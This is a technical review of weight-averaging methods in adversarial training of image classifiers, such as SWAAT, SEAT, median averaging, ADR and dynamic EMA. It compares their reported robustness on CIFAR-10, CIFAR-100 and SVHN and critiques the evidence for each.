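Suppose two networks each classify an input correctly with a margin of 1, and the ensemble uses their mean margin. An attack on the first network lowers its margin by 1.5 but the second network's by only 0.3. The margins are now −0.5 and 0.7, so the first network is wrong, but the ensemble is still right because the mean is 0.1. Training on attacks against individual networks therefore never exposes the ensemble to its own worst case. An attack on the ensemble might instead lower both margins by 1.1, which makes the mean −0.1 and the ensemble wrong. But each network then trains on a weaker attack than one aimed at it alone, which could lower its margin by 1.5.

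Hwang and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Grefenstette and colleagues, in which ensembles trained on attacks against the whole group were more robust than ensembles of separately trained networks. This shows that the choice of attack target matters, but separate training can still help. Rebuffi and colleagues found that pairs of separately trained networks clearly beat single ones.

### Putting the average back into training

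Hwang and colleagues designed their method, SWAAT (stochastic weight average based adversarial training), to avoid the dilemma. SWAAT copies the average back into the network after every epoch, so the first attacks of the next epoch target the ensemble, and later attacks target weights that have moved only slightly from it. Hwang and colleagues argue that the mismatch is no worse than in ordinary training, where each update also makes the previous attacks slightly out of date.

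Before each new epoch, SWAAT also changes the training data in two steps:

1. Attack the whole training set using the averaged network and mark the images it misclassifies.
2. Draw the next epoch's training images at random with replacement, making the marked images three times as likely to appear.

These steps, called hard example mining, change the training data to make the checkpoints more varied, and are separate from averaging. For example, if the averaged network fails on 40% of the training images, those images make up two-thirds of the next epoch's draws.

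The next table compares SWAAT, including hard example mining, with plain adversarial training. All figures come from the best checkpoint, so the differences reflect more than reduced robust overfitting.

| Dataset | Network | Clean, plain | Clean, SWAAT | PGD-20, plain | PGD-20, SWAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 82.91% | 83.85% | 52.76% | 58.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 87.01% | 87.98% | 56.23% | 60.57% |
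| CIFAR-100 | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 51.17% | 55.08% | 25.64% | 28.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 57.77% | 59.84% | 28.62% | 31.07% |
| SVHN | Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 91.76% | 92.61% | 58.50% | 61.48% |

The SVHN result is less reliable than the others. Under ten-step PGD, the best plain checkpoint scored 67.35%, above SWAAT's 62.98%. But the plain network averaged 57.40% over five neighbouring epochs, compared with 62.57% for SWAAT, so the 67.35% looks like an outlier or a mistake.

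On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, SWAAT raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by 5.55 points, from 53.01% to 58.56%. A separate comparison of resampling methods has a baseline of 56.08%, which must be SWAAT without resampling, since plain training reached only 53.01%. Hard example mining therefore accounts for 2.48 points of the gain and the rest of the method for 3.07. Averaging alone may account for less than 3.07 points, because SWAAT also copies the average back into training and uses four times the usual learning rate.

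Variety in the training data did not help by itself. Drawing images with replacement but without favouring the difficult ones lowered accuracy to 55.67%. This misses about 37% of the images in each epoch, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that the loss outweighed any benefit from variety. Mining less often, or reusing the attacks from training to save computation, gave accuracies between 57.04% and 58.13%. The benefit of mining therefore probably comes from the extra training on difficult images.

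Hwang and colleagues did not test SWAAT with AutoAttack, but they ran PGD for 1,000 steps, which lowered the smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 58.56% to 58.13%. With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy fell to zero, as it should if the gradients are informative. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation, and accuracy rose from 78.10% to 81.66%. These checks make a broken evaluation less likely, but running PGD for more steps does not replace testing with an attack that uses a different loss.

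The gain from hard example mining is the result that most needs a stronger test. GAIRAT, another training method, gives more weight to images that PGD can fool in few steps. Wang and Wang found that it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 from 48.29% to 54.76% but lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.37% to 31.25%. SWAAT changes the data less precisely and may not have this problem, but its PGD results cannot rule it out.

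### Self-ensemble adversarial training

Wang and Wang call their method self-ensemble adversarial training (SEAT), although training does not use the average. SEAT keeps an EMA of the weights, updated at every step, with a warmed-up decay rate. It differs from earlier EMAs mainly in its learning rate, which declines gradually instead of dropping in steps.

Their reason is that checkpoints become too similar when the learning rate is low. They measured how much a network's outputs differed from those of its recent checkpoints, and the difference shrank after each cut in the learning rate. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

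| Training | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 48.29% | 44.37% |
| EMA, stepped learning rate | 54.58% | 45.85% |
| EMA, cosine | 55.09% | 50.48% |
| EMA, piecewise linear (SEAT) | 56.02% | 51.30% |
| EMA, cyclic | 56.03% | 51.44% |

With the stepped schedule, averaging added 6.29 points under PGD-20 but only 1.48 under AutoAttack. Switching to the piecewise linear schedule added another 5.45 points under AutoAttack. A Wide ResNet-32-10 showed a similar pattern, rising from 48.17% without averaging to 49.96% with a stepped schedule and 55.67% with a piecewise linear one.

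These results don't show that averaging caused the whole improvement. Wang and Wang give no AutoAttack results for unaveraged networks trained on the gradual schedules, so some of the gain could come from better individual checkpoints. Their baseline is also low. Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues reached 48.81% with an early-stopped ResNet-18 and no averaging. Using that figure as the baseline would reduce SEAT's advantage to about 2.5 points, although the training set-ups differ.

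Wang and Wang also built ensembles by averaging predictions. An ensemble of four networks trained by different methods had 46.17% accuracy under AutoAttack, lower than the 48.2% its TRADES network achieved alone. The ensemble included GAIRAT, which was very weak under this attack. An ensemble of five TRADES networks with different settings reached 49.2%. SEAT beat both ensembles, but its checkpoints were trained with a different objective and learning-rate schedule, so the comparison does not show that averaging weights is better than averaging predictions.

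### Taking the median

Robust overfitting limits what any average of late checkpoints can achieve. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2024) propose median-ensemble adversarial training (*MEAT*), which sets each weight to the median, rather than the mean, of its values at successive checkpoints. If a weight takes the values 0.10, 0.11, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.60, the mean is 0.208 and the median is 0.11. The idea comes from image processing, where a median filter removes isolated bad pixels that an averaging filter would spread out.

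They trained a Wide ResNet-34-10 for 120 epochs and began collecting checkpoints at epoch 60. These are the results under AutoAttack:

| Method | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, final | CIFAR-100, best | CIFAR-100, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 45.62% | 41.99% | 22.48% | 16.98% |
| Weight averaging | 52.79% | 49.88% | 28.83% | 25.19% |
| SEAT | 54.82% | 47.95% | 29.70% | 22.08% |
| Median | 55.20% | 54.26% | 30.64% | 27.42% |

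The median reduced robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Its final accuracy was 4.38 points above the ordinary average's and 6.31 above SEAT's. But at the best checkpoint it beat SEAT by only 0.38 points, and Hu and colleagues don't report the spread between runs. With early stopping, the choice between a median and an EMA may matter little. They also define their main control as an EMA in one place and describe it as an equal-weight average in another, so it is unclear which they used.

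They argue that overfitting gives some weights extreme values, which the median discards. As evidence, they show that the weights in the median network's last convolutional layer have a narrower distribution. This does not establish that the discarded values were outliers compared with the same weight's values at other checkpoints. If overfitting makes a weight drift steadily in one direction, its median and mean are the same. The median also offers no protection once most of the checkpoints have overfitted, which may be why the median network still lost 3.22 points on CIFAR-100.

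An exact median also needs more storage than an average, because a running total is not enough to compute it. Taking the median of one checkpoint per epoch over 60 epochs would mean keeping 60 copies of the network.

### The average as a teacher

Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), a method by Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues, uses the EMA network to produce training labels. An ordinary label gives all the probability to one class, even if the image resembles several. ADR gives some of that probability to other plausible classes, based on the averaged network's predictions.

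For each clean image, the averaged network, or teacher, predicts a set of class probabilities. A setting called the temperature spreads them out so that they are less confident. ADR then mixes the teacher's prediction $P_{\mathrm{EMA}}(x)$ with the original label $y$:

$$P(x) = \lambda_x\,P_{\mathrm{EMA}}(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,y.$$

The mixed label replaces the original one in both the attack and the gradient step. As the teacher improves, the base value of $\lambda_x$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 on CIFAR-10, and the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2.

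If the teacher gives a wrong class the highest probability, ADR reduces $\lambda_x$ by the difference between that probability and the true class's, so that the true class always has the highest probability in the mixed label. Suppose the image shows a dog, but the teacher gives 0.5 to "cat" and 0.3 to "dog". A base value of 0.8 falls to 0.6, and the mixed label gives 0.3 to "cat" and 0.58 to "dog".

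ADR uses the averaged network as a teacher and tests the network that the teacher trained, whereas ordinary weight averaging tests the averaged network itself. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ADR raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 24.95% to 26.87% at the best checkpoint and from 19.66% to 24.23% at the end of training.

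Much of this gain may come from softer labels in general. Yu-Yu Wu and colleagues tried label smoothing, which spreads the extra probability evenly over all classes and needs no teacher. With the same rising schedule for $\lambda_x$, it reached a robust accuracy of 49.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 50.4% for ADR and 48.8% for ordinary labels. The teacher's information about which classes resemble each other therefore added about 0.6 points, and repeated runs would be needed to confirm so small a difference.

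### Telling the ensemble and flatness accounts apart

The two accounts are closer than they first appear. Fix an image, perturbed or not, and expand its loss $L$ around the average. If the network is nearly linear in its weights over the range of the checkpoints, then

$$\sum_i a_i L(\theta_i) - L(\bar\theta) \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\,\Delta_i^\top H_L\,\Delta_i \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i a_i\,(z_i-\bar z)^\top H_z\,(z_i-\bar z).$$

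Here $z_i$ is the vector of logits from checkpoint $i$, $\bar z$ is the mean of these vectors, and $H_L$ and $H_z$ are the curvatures of the loss with respect to the weights and the logits. The middle and last expressions describe the same improvement over a typical checkpoint, first in terms of curvature along the directions that separate the checkpoints and then in terms of how much their outputs disagree.

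An ensemble can gain from disagreement among its checkpoints even if the curvature is the same everywhere, so the ensemble account doesn't require averaging to reach a flatter region. In the flatness account, the average must have lower curvature than the checkpoints so that its low loss carries over better to new images.

Some of the evidence for each account fits the other equally well. Wang and Wang found that averaging helped less when the checkpoints were similar, but averaging nearly identical weights cannot change the curvature much either. They also plotted a smoother loss around SEAT than around a single network, but at losses as high as about $10^{36}$, so the plots mostly show networks that the perturbation has already ruined. The measurements of Stutz and colleagues are more informative and favour the ensemble account, because their averaged network was more robust than the baseline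 without being flatter under random noise.

The median results are harder to explain as an ensemble effect. The differences between the checkpoints' weights and the median do not generally sum to zero, so the linear term in the expansion remains and the median network need not behave like the mean of its checkpoints' outputs. If the median reliably beats the mean, something other than output averaging must contribute to its advantage.

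A direct test would save the checkpoints from one run and compare their averaged weights with an ensemble that averages their outputs, using the same averaging coefficients for both. Each would face attacks designed against it. Equal robust accuracy would suggest that the ensemble effect is enough to explain the gain. If the averaged weights were clearly more robust, flatness or some other property of their location in weight space would have to explain the difference. Rebuffi and colleagues compared weight averaging with ensembles of separate runs, and Wang and Wang compared it with ensembles of different methods, so neither comparison isolates the effect. The test needs no extra training, although every step of the attack on the ensemble would need gradients through all the checkpoints.

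## Robust overfitting, data augmentation and extra data

If an averaged network acts as an ensemble of its checkpoints, its robustness depends on how robust those checkpoints are. Robust overfitting makes the late ones worse, so averaging should help more when combined with something that prevents this decline. Softer training labels, augmentation (random changes to the training images) and extra data can all do this.

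### Averaging and distillation

In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) paired SWA with knowledge distillation, which trains a network partly to match a teacher network's predictions. They suspected that robust overfitting arises partly because the network fits the adversarial examples from early in training too closely, and that softer targets would discourage this. According to AI-Scholar's summary, *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, their loss is a weighted sum of the usual adversarial loss and two distillation terms, one using an adversarially trained teacher and the other an ordinarily trained one.

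Combining distillation with SWA raised clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68 points and robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points across five image datasets, two threat models and three training methods. These ranges do not isolate the effect of SWA.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) reruns the combination with a ResNet-18 and evaluates it under AutoAttack. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs, and SWA started at epoch 80, when the learning rate was first cut. The table also includes a version of distillation, marked "tuned", whose settings are chosen automatically using validation data.

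| Dataset | Method | Best checkpoint | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain adversarial training | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | One robust teacher | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two teachers and SWA | 49.98% | 49.89% | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Two teachers and an EMA, $\tau = 0.999$ | 49.00% | 48.04% | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10 | One robust teacher, tuned | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
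| CIFAR-10 | Two teachers and SWA, tuned | 50.03% | 50.05% | −0.02 |
| SVHN | Plain adversarial training | 47.83% | 39.77% | 8.06 |
| SVHN | Two teachers and SWA | 47.88% | 46.46% | 1.42 |
| SVHN | Two teachers and SWA, tuned | 50.58% | 50.09% | 0.49 |

On CIFAR-10, the original combination removed almost all of the overfitting and beat the early-stopped plain network by 2.63 points of robust accuracy. On SVHN, it removed most of the overfitting but beat the early-stopped plain network by only 0.05 points of robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy was 1.41 points higher.

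None of these runs uses SWA without distillation. Adding SWA and the second teacher to the first teacher raised the final accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.56 points, but part of that gain may come from the second teacher. Comparing the two ways of averaging avoids this problem, because both runs use the same teachers and start averaging at epoch 80. The choice of average changed the best accuracy by 0.98 points and the final accuracy by 1.85 points.

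The weaker result is probably due to the EMA consisting almost entirely of weights from the last few epochs. The decay rate of 0.999 comes from Rebuffi and colleagues, who used batches of 512. The rerun used batches of 128, which shortens the half-life of 693 updates from 7.1 epochs to 1.8. If the better run averaged its checkpoints equally, as SWA does in the strict sense, those from near the peak counted as much as later ones in the final average. Starting the EMA at the beginning of training made almost no difference, with a final accuracy of 48.01%.

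Without any averaging, tuned distillation left only 0.25 points of overfitting. Adding SWA and the second teacher still raised the best accuracy by 0.98 points, compared with only 0.30 points when the short EMA replaced SWA. Averaging may help even when there is little overfitting, but these single runs cannot separate its effect from the second teacher's.

*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* also proposes a reason why the checkpoints deteriorate. An attack alters an image, but training keeps the original label. If that label is right for the altered image with a probability of only 90%, treating it as certain has much the same effect as mislabelling 10% of the training images, and a network that fits such labels closely will do worse on new images. Softer labels reduce the mismatch. Averaging does not change the labels, so the underlying weights continue to overfit, and averaging them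 can only limit the damage.

### The case for steadier checkpoints

An EMA gradually loses the older, better weights, so it can overfit too. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 alone, using their standard set-up, which includes an EMA with a decay rate of 0.995. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 54.37% at epoch 91 to 45.29% at epoch 400. This fall of 9.08 points is as severe as those in networks trained without averaging.

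Rebuffi and colleagues proposed that averaging helps more when robust accuracy holds steady from one checkpoint to the next. They based this on viewing the average as an ensemble. They had also noticed that averaging still improved a network that was trained with extra images and did not overfit.

Timing is another reason to expect this. For many epochs after the learning rate drops, a long-memory EMA still includes the less robust weights from before the drop. If the new checkpoints are already losing robustness by the time those weights fade, the average never consists mainly of robust weights. If the new checkpoints stay robust, averaging can continue for longer.

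### Testing the hypothesis with augmentation

Rice and colleagues found that data augmentation reduces robust overfitting but does not improve on early stopping, so it can make checkpoints steadier without raising their peak robust accuracy. This makes it possible to test the effect of steadier checkpoints separately from that of a higher peak, without new data.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-28-10 with TRADES on CIFAR-10. Their baseline augmentation pads each image by four pixels on every side and takes a random crop of the original size. They compared it with MixUp (blended images), Cutout (blank patches) and CutMix (pasted patches).

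Without averaging, MixUp's robust accuracy stayed steady after the learning rate was cut, but its peak was clearly lower than the baseline's. With averaging, MixUp overtook the baseline because its steadier checkpoints more than made up for their lower peak. The averaged baseline network slowly declined after the cut, while the averaged MixUp network improved until the end of training.

Cutout and CutMix are a closer comparison, because without averaging both reached about the same peak robust accuracy under PGD as the baseline. Cutout then overfit but CutMix did not, and CutMix gained more from averaging, as the hypothesis predicts. The next table gives robust accuracy under strong attacks, with early stopping in every case.

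| Augmentation | No averaging | EMA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27% | 49.74% | 7.47 |
| Padding and cropping | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | 52.53% | 57.50% | 4.97 |

I calculated the CutMix figure without averaging from the 3.82-point gap that Rebuffi and colleagues report between a single network and a pair. The contrast with the baseline is striking but may be slightly overstated, because they normally used a decay rate of 0.999, which suits CutMix, while the baseline did best at 0.9925.

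With averaging, CutMix beat the baseline by 3.06 points and MixUp beat it by 0.91. Cutout also beat MixUp, even though Cutout overfits and MixUp does not. The best augmentation for averaging therefore depends on how robust the checkpoints are, as well as how steady they are.

The first row of the table fits the hypothesis poorly. Training without augmentation should encourage overfitting, yet averaging added 7.47 points, more than it did with CutMix. The unaugmented network may have peaked before the learning rate cut, when the rate was still high and the weights were noisy. Averaging can remove much of that noise. Gowal and colleagues found that an averaged network reached about 50% accuracy under PGD early in training, close to the 49.74% here. If this explanation is right, averaging helps in two separate ways, by reducing noise and by combining checkpoints that are already good, and the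 hypothesis covers only the second.

### Which augmentations work best

The MixUp setting $\alpha$ controls how evenly the two images are blended. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained without weight averaging, an $\alpha$ too close to zero left most images nearly unchanged and led to overfitting, while a large $\alpha$ led to underfitting, in which the network fits even its training data poorly. With weight averaging, MixUp worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, which produces images close to the originals.

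Cutout and CutMix, in contrast, worked best with large patches. The best patch was 20 pixels wide and covered up to 39% of a 32-pixel-wide image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that robust training needs augmentations that preserve low-level features such as edges and textures. MixUp overlays one image on another and disturbs these features everywhere, while CutMix leaves them intact within each patch.

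They found some support for this idea by testing the operations in RandAugment, a collection of random image changes, one at a time. Inverting the colours lowered robust accuracy on validation images by 5 to 7 points compared with the median operation, and reducing the number of colour levels lowered it by up to 4.2 points. Removing the three most harmful operations raised the averaged network's robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%, and combining the rest with CutMix gave 58.09%. They chose which operations to remove after seeing these results, so the improvement partly reflects extra tuning.

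Their best network without extra data was a Wide ResNet-70-16 trained with CutMix and averaging, which reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the same architecture with cropping and averaging. CutMix helped ordinary ResNets less than Wide ResNets. In an averaged ResNet-18, it raised robust accuracy from 50.52% to 52.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. CutMix added only 0.49 points on SVHN, where many images contain more than one digit and a pasted patch can easily introduce a misleading digit.

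Termini's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Training of Deep Neural Networks*, extends the combination of augmentation and SWA to FMix, which joins two images along irregular boundaries. Like CutMix, FMix keeps local detail intact, so it should work well if the idea about low-level features is right. The thesis tests a wide range of attacks with very small perturbations. It also introduces SimpleNet, a shallower network whose average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, was considerably higher than a ResNet-18's.

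These results bear only indirectly on the hypothesis of Rebuffi and colleagues. Termini describes robust overfitting as learning to resist the attack used in training while remaining vulnerable to others. Rice and colleagues use the term differently, and resistance to a wider range of attacks is a different measure from the gap between the best and final checkpoints. The comparison between SimpleNet and ResNet-18 also changes the architecture, so it cannot isolate the effect of SWA. Small perturbations may also make the benefit of averaging harder to see, because *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* links robust overfitting to the size of the perturbations used in training.

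### Extra real images

Adding 500,000 images from a large web collection, with labels assigned by a classifier, stops robust overfitting in a Wide ResNet-28-10. Rebuffi and colleagues found that weight averaging still raised this network's accuracy under PGD, so averaging can help even without robust overfitting.

The size of the gain is less favourable to their hypothesis, which predicts that averaging should help more once the checkpoints stop deteriorating. Gowal and colleagues measured a smaller gain with extra data (0.73 points) than without it (1.41 points). Without extra data, early stopping can miss the unaveraged network's brief peak, which may explain part of the larger gain. With extra data there is no brief peak, so averaging loses this advantage. With so few runs, the difference could also be noise.

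CutMix helps less once extra images have removed the overfitting. When Rebuffi and colleagues combined it with averaging and the same 500,000 images, it lowered the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet-28-10 from 63.05% to 62.06% but raised that of a Wide ResNet-70-16 from 65.88% to 66.56%. They think the smaller network lacked the capacity to learn from both the extra images and the altered ones. Capacity cannot be the whole explanation, because CutMix improved both networks under an $\ell_2$ bound, by 0.88 and 1.19 points.

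### Generated images

A generative model trained only on the original dataset can also supply extra images. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of their augmentation paper, explain why this might help. Ordinary augmentation produces variations on existing training images, and they found that an augmented image's nearest real neighbour was usually in the training set rather than the test set. The nearest neighbours of images from the web collection were well spread over both sets, which suggests that those images add more variety.

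Training on images generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 63.58%, and adding augmentation raised it to 64.20%. Augmentation added 0.62 points on top of the generated images, compared with the 2.93 points that CutMix had added without them, so the two sources of variety partly replace each other.

Wang and colleagues repeated the approach with a better diffusion model and varied the number of images. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so a network trained on more images saw each one less often. These are their results for a Wide ResNet-28-10 under AutoAttack:

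| Generated images | Best checkpoint | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% | 9.08 |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% | 6.86 |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% | 5.43 |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% | 0.80 |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% | −0.01 |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% | −0.15 |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% | 0.02 |

Doubling the dataset with 50,000 generated images removed only about a quarter of the overfitting. Adding 500,000 removed all of it, and the best checkpoint came at epoch 395 of 400. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

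The quality of the images matters too. When the diffusion model took only five steps to produce each image, the images were poor and the network trained on a million of them reached 57.78%. With twenty steps per image, the network reached 63.35%.

Augmentation no longer helped when training included a million good extra images. CutMix gave 62.81%, Cutout 63.30% and plain cropping 63.35%. The standard deviation over five runs of plain cropping was 0.12 points, so the drop with CutMix is probably real. This fits the idea that CutMix improves averaged networks mainly by preventing overfitting, which the extra images had already done. Altering the images further may only make them harder to learn.

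The effect of averaging on these networks is less clear, because EMA was part of the standard set-up and comparing different amounts of data does not isolate it. The learning-rate schedule suggests that the effect was small by the end of training. Wang and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which normally brings the learning rate close to zero. Three epochs before the end of a 400-epoch cosine decline, the rate is about 0.014% of its peak. With batches of 512 and a decay rate of 0.995 per step, those last three epochs supply about three-quarters of the average. The weights barely change during them, so the averaged network should be almost identical to the unaveraged one.

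The same reasoning explains why the EMA gave so little protection when Wang and colleagues trained without generated images. It covered only the last few epochs, long after the peak. Rebuffi and colleagues, by contrast, kept the learning rate at a tenth of its initial value for the last third of training, so their weights kept changing and the average combined a more varied set of weights.

The benefit of averaging may therefore depend as much on the schedule as on the amount of data. Since an EMA leaves training unchanged, testing the unaveraged weights from the same runs would measure its contribution directly, but would require a second round of attacks. Testing both sets of weights at several points during training would also show whether an averaged network could reach the same robustness in fewer epochs.

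## Weight averaging in single-step adversarial training

Averaging late weights works only if those weights are robust. Single-step adversarial training takes far less compute than multi-step PGD training, but its weights can lose nearly all their robustness within one epoch. An ordinary EMA then includes more and more non-robust weights. Two methods from 2023 try to keep those weights out of the average.

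### Training with one attack step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full limit $\varepsilon$. FGSM-RS, which Wong and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a random start. It draws a starting perturbation $\eta$, with each pixel's change uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and then takes a single step:

$$\delta = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x+\eta),y\big)\Big), \qquad \alpha = 1.25\,\varepsilon.$$

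With a limit of 8/255, the step is 10/255, so the projection often has to cut a pixel's change back to the limit.

FGSM-RS computes two gradients per batch, one for the attack and one for the weights, whereas training with ten-step PGD computes eleven. In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, a ResNet-18 took 0.9 hours to train on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS and 4.4 hours with PGD. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the times were 44.5 and 211.2 hours.

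### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training saves computation but risks catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD collapses to almost zero while accuracy under the single-step training attack rises. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training collapsed at about epoch 20, and adding a random start (FGSM-RS) only delayed the collapse until about epoch 70. Two-step PGD training did not collapse, nor did a short FGSM-RS run of 30 epochs with a cyclic learning rate, which reached 42.92% accuracy under AutoAttack.

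A single step finds the worst perturbation only if the loss is nearly linear in the input throughout the allowed set. If the loss curves, the gradient at the starting point poorly predicts the loss a full step away, and the perturbed image may be easier to classify than the original. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls such images abnormal adversarial examples and reports that a few appear before the collapse. A longer step makes a collapse more likely, so *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) uses smaller steps for images with large gradients.

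Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a ResNet-18 every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero, after which the network was in effect training on clean images.

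### What happens to a fixed-decay average

At each update, an exponential moving average (EMA) with a fixed decay rate gives the new weights the same share whether they are robust or collapsed. With a decay rate of 0.999 and batches of 128, collapsed weights make up 32% of the average one epoch after the collapse and 86% after five. If the collapse comes at epoch 70 of 110, the robust weights from before it make up less than a millionth of the final average.

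After a collapse, an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights gradually loses its robust weights, but an average of collapsed weights could still be robust if their errors cancelled. Pan found some evidence of this in 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from *FastAT Benchmark* by Pan and Yao (2026), which used a decay rate of 0.9995. The EMA collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights in four runs and had not collapsed by the end of training in the other seven. With this decay rate, weights from after the collapse make up 99% of the average after 24 epochs.

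Some of the seven runs may have ended too soon for the EMA to collapse. The current weights may also have recovered in some of them, because Pan's definition of a collapse requires PGD accuracy to stay below 10% for only three more epochs.

Pan argues that the weights drift in directions that barely affect the training loss, so training doesn't correct the drift. Along straight lines from the EMA weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69–77%, with most of the drop coming after the first 60–80% of the distance. Pan argues that averaging largely cancels the drift if it has no consistent direction.

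The informal proof of that last step is weak. It assumes that the variance of the drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk, but that the variance of its average shrinks. The variance of a random walk's average also grows, and is about a third of the variance of the walk's endpoint. Pan also acknowledges that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction and eventually shifts the average too.

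### Testing a plain EMA

The prior-guided paper and *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2023) both added averaging to FGSM-RS. Both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs against perturbations of up to 8/255. The table combines their results, including those for their own methods, D-EMA and Auto-EMA. SE-EMA is the averaging method from SEAT.

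| Average | Checkpoint | Clean | PGD-50 | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Best | 73.81% | 41.26% | 39.84% | 37.07% |
| None | Final | 83.82% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Plain EMA | Best | 78.75% | 50.55% | 48.79% | 45.15% |
| Plain EMA | Final | 84.90% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SE-EMA | Final | 84.80% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| D-EMA | Best | 79.44% | 51.02% | 49.29% | 46.63% |
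| D-EMA | Final | 79.50% | 50.76% | 49.07% | 46.57% |
| Auto-EMA | Final | 83.62% | 49.90% | 49.42% | 46.53% |

The two papers share a first author and report the same final results as each other for FGSM-RS, both without averaging and with a plain EMA, so they do not provide independent confirmation.

Both papers conclude that a plain EMA does little for FGSM-RS. That holds for the final weights, but at the best checkpoint the EMA added 8.08 points under AutoAttack. The learning rate stayed at 0.1 until epoch 100, so the unaveraged network peaked while its weights were still noisy, and averaging could remove much of that noise. The 30-epoch run without averaging is a stronger FGSM-RS baseline, at 42.92%. The early-stopped EMA is 2.23 points above it, although the schedules differ.

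Poor batch-normalisation statistics probably did not cause the EMA's collapse. Pan's EMA performed no better than chance until Pan recalculated these statistics, whereas the collapsed EMA in the table still had a clean accuracy of 84.90%.

### Dynamic decay

D-EMA, the averaging rule in the prior-guided method, changes the decay rate according to how well the training attack is working. After each training step, it does the following:

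1. Divide the network's accuracy on the batch's adversarial images by its accuracy on the clean versions. Call this ratio $\Lambda$.
2. If $\Lambda$ is below a threshold $\nu$, update the average at the usual decay rate $\tau$.
3. Otherwise, use the decay rate $\tau\Lambda/\nu$, so that the current weights count for less.

When the single-step attack works, the network misclassifies many images and the ratio stays low. After a collapse, the attack fails on most images and the ratio approaches one. Training already generates the adversarial images, so the rule needs no additional attack.

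The printed D-EMA formula needs a cap of one on the decay rate. With a usual rate of 0.999 and a threshold of 0.82, for example, the new rate exceeds one when the ratio passes about 0.821. The update would then push the average away from the current weights, and repeated updates would make it grow without bound. With the cap, the average stops changing almost as soon as the ratio passes the threshold.

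The prior-guided method combines D-EMA with two other components. It stores the gradient signs for each image from earlier epochs and uses them to choose the starting perturbation, giving more weight to gradients from successful attacks. It also penalises the squared difference between the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack step.

### Automatic averaging in LAW

LAW stands for Lipschitz regularisation and auto weight averaging. Its averaging rule, Auto-EMA, uses the same ratio as D-EMA but makes the switch explicit:

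$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \begin{cases}\tau\bar\theta+(1-\tau)\theta & \text{if } \Lambda \le T,\\ \bar\theta & \text{if } \Lambda > T.\end{cases}$$

The paper's reasoning requires this rule, but one sentence in the paper reverses the inequality, admitting weights when the ratio is above the threshold. The printed formula also shrinks the average slightly whenever a set of weights is rejected, although the text says the average stays unchanged.

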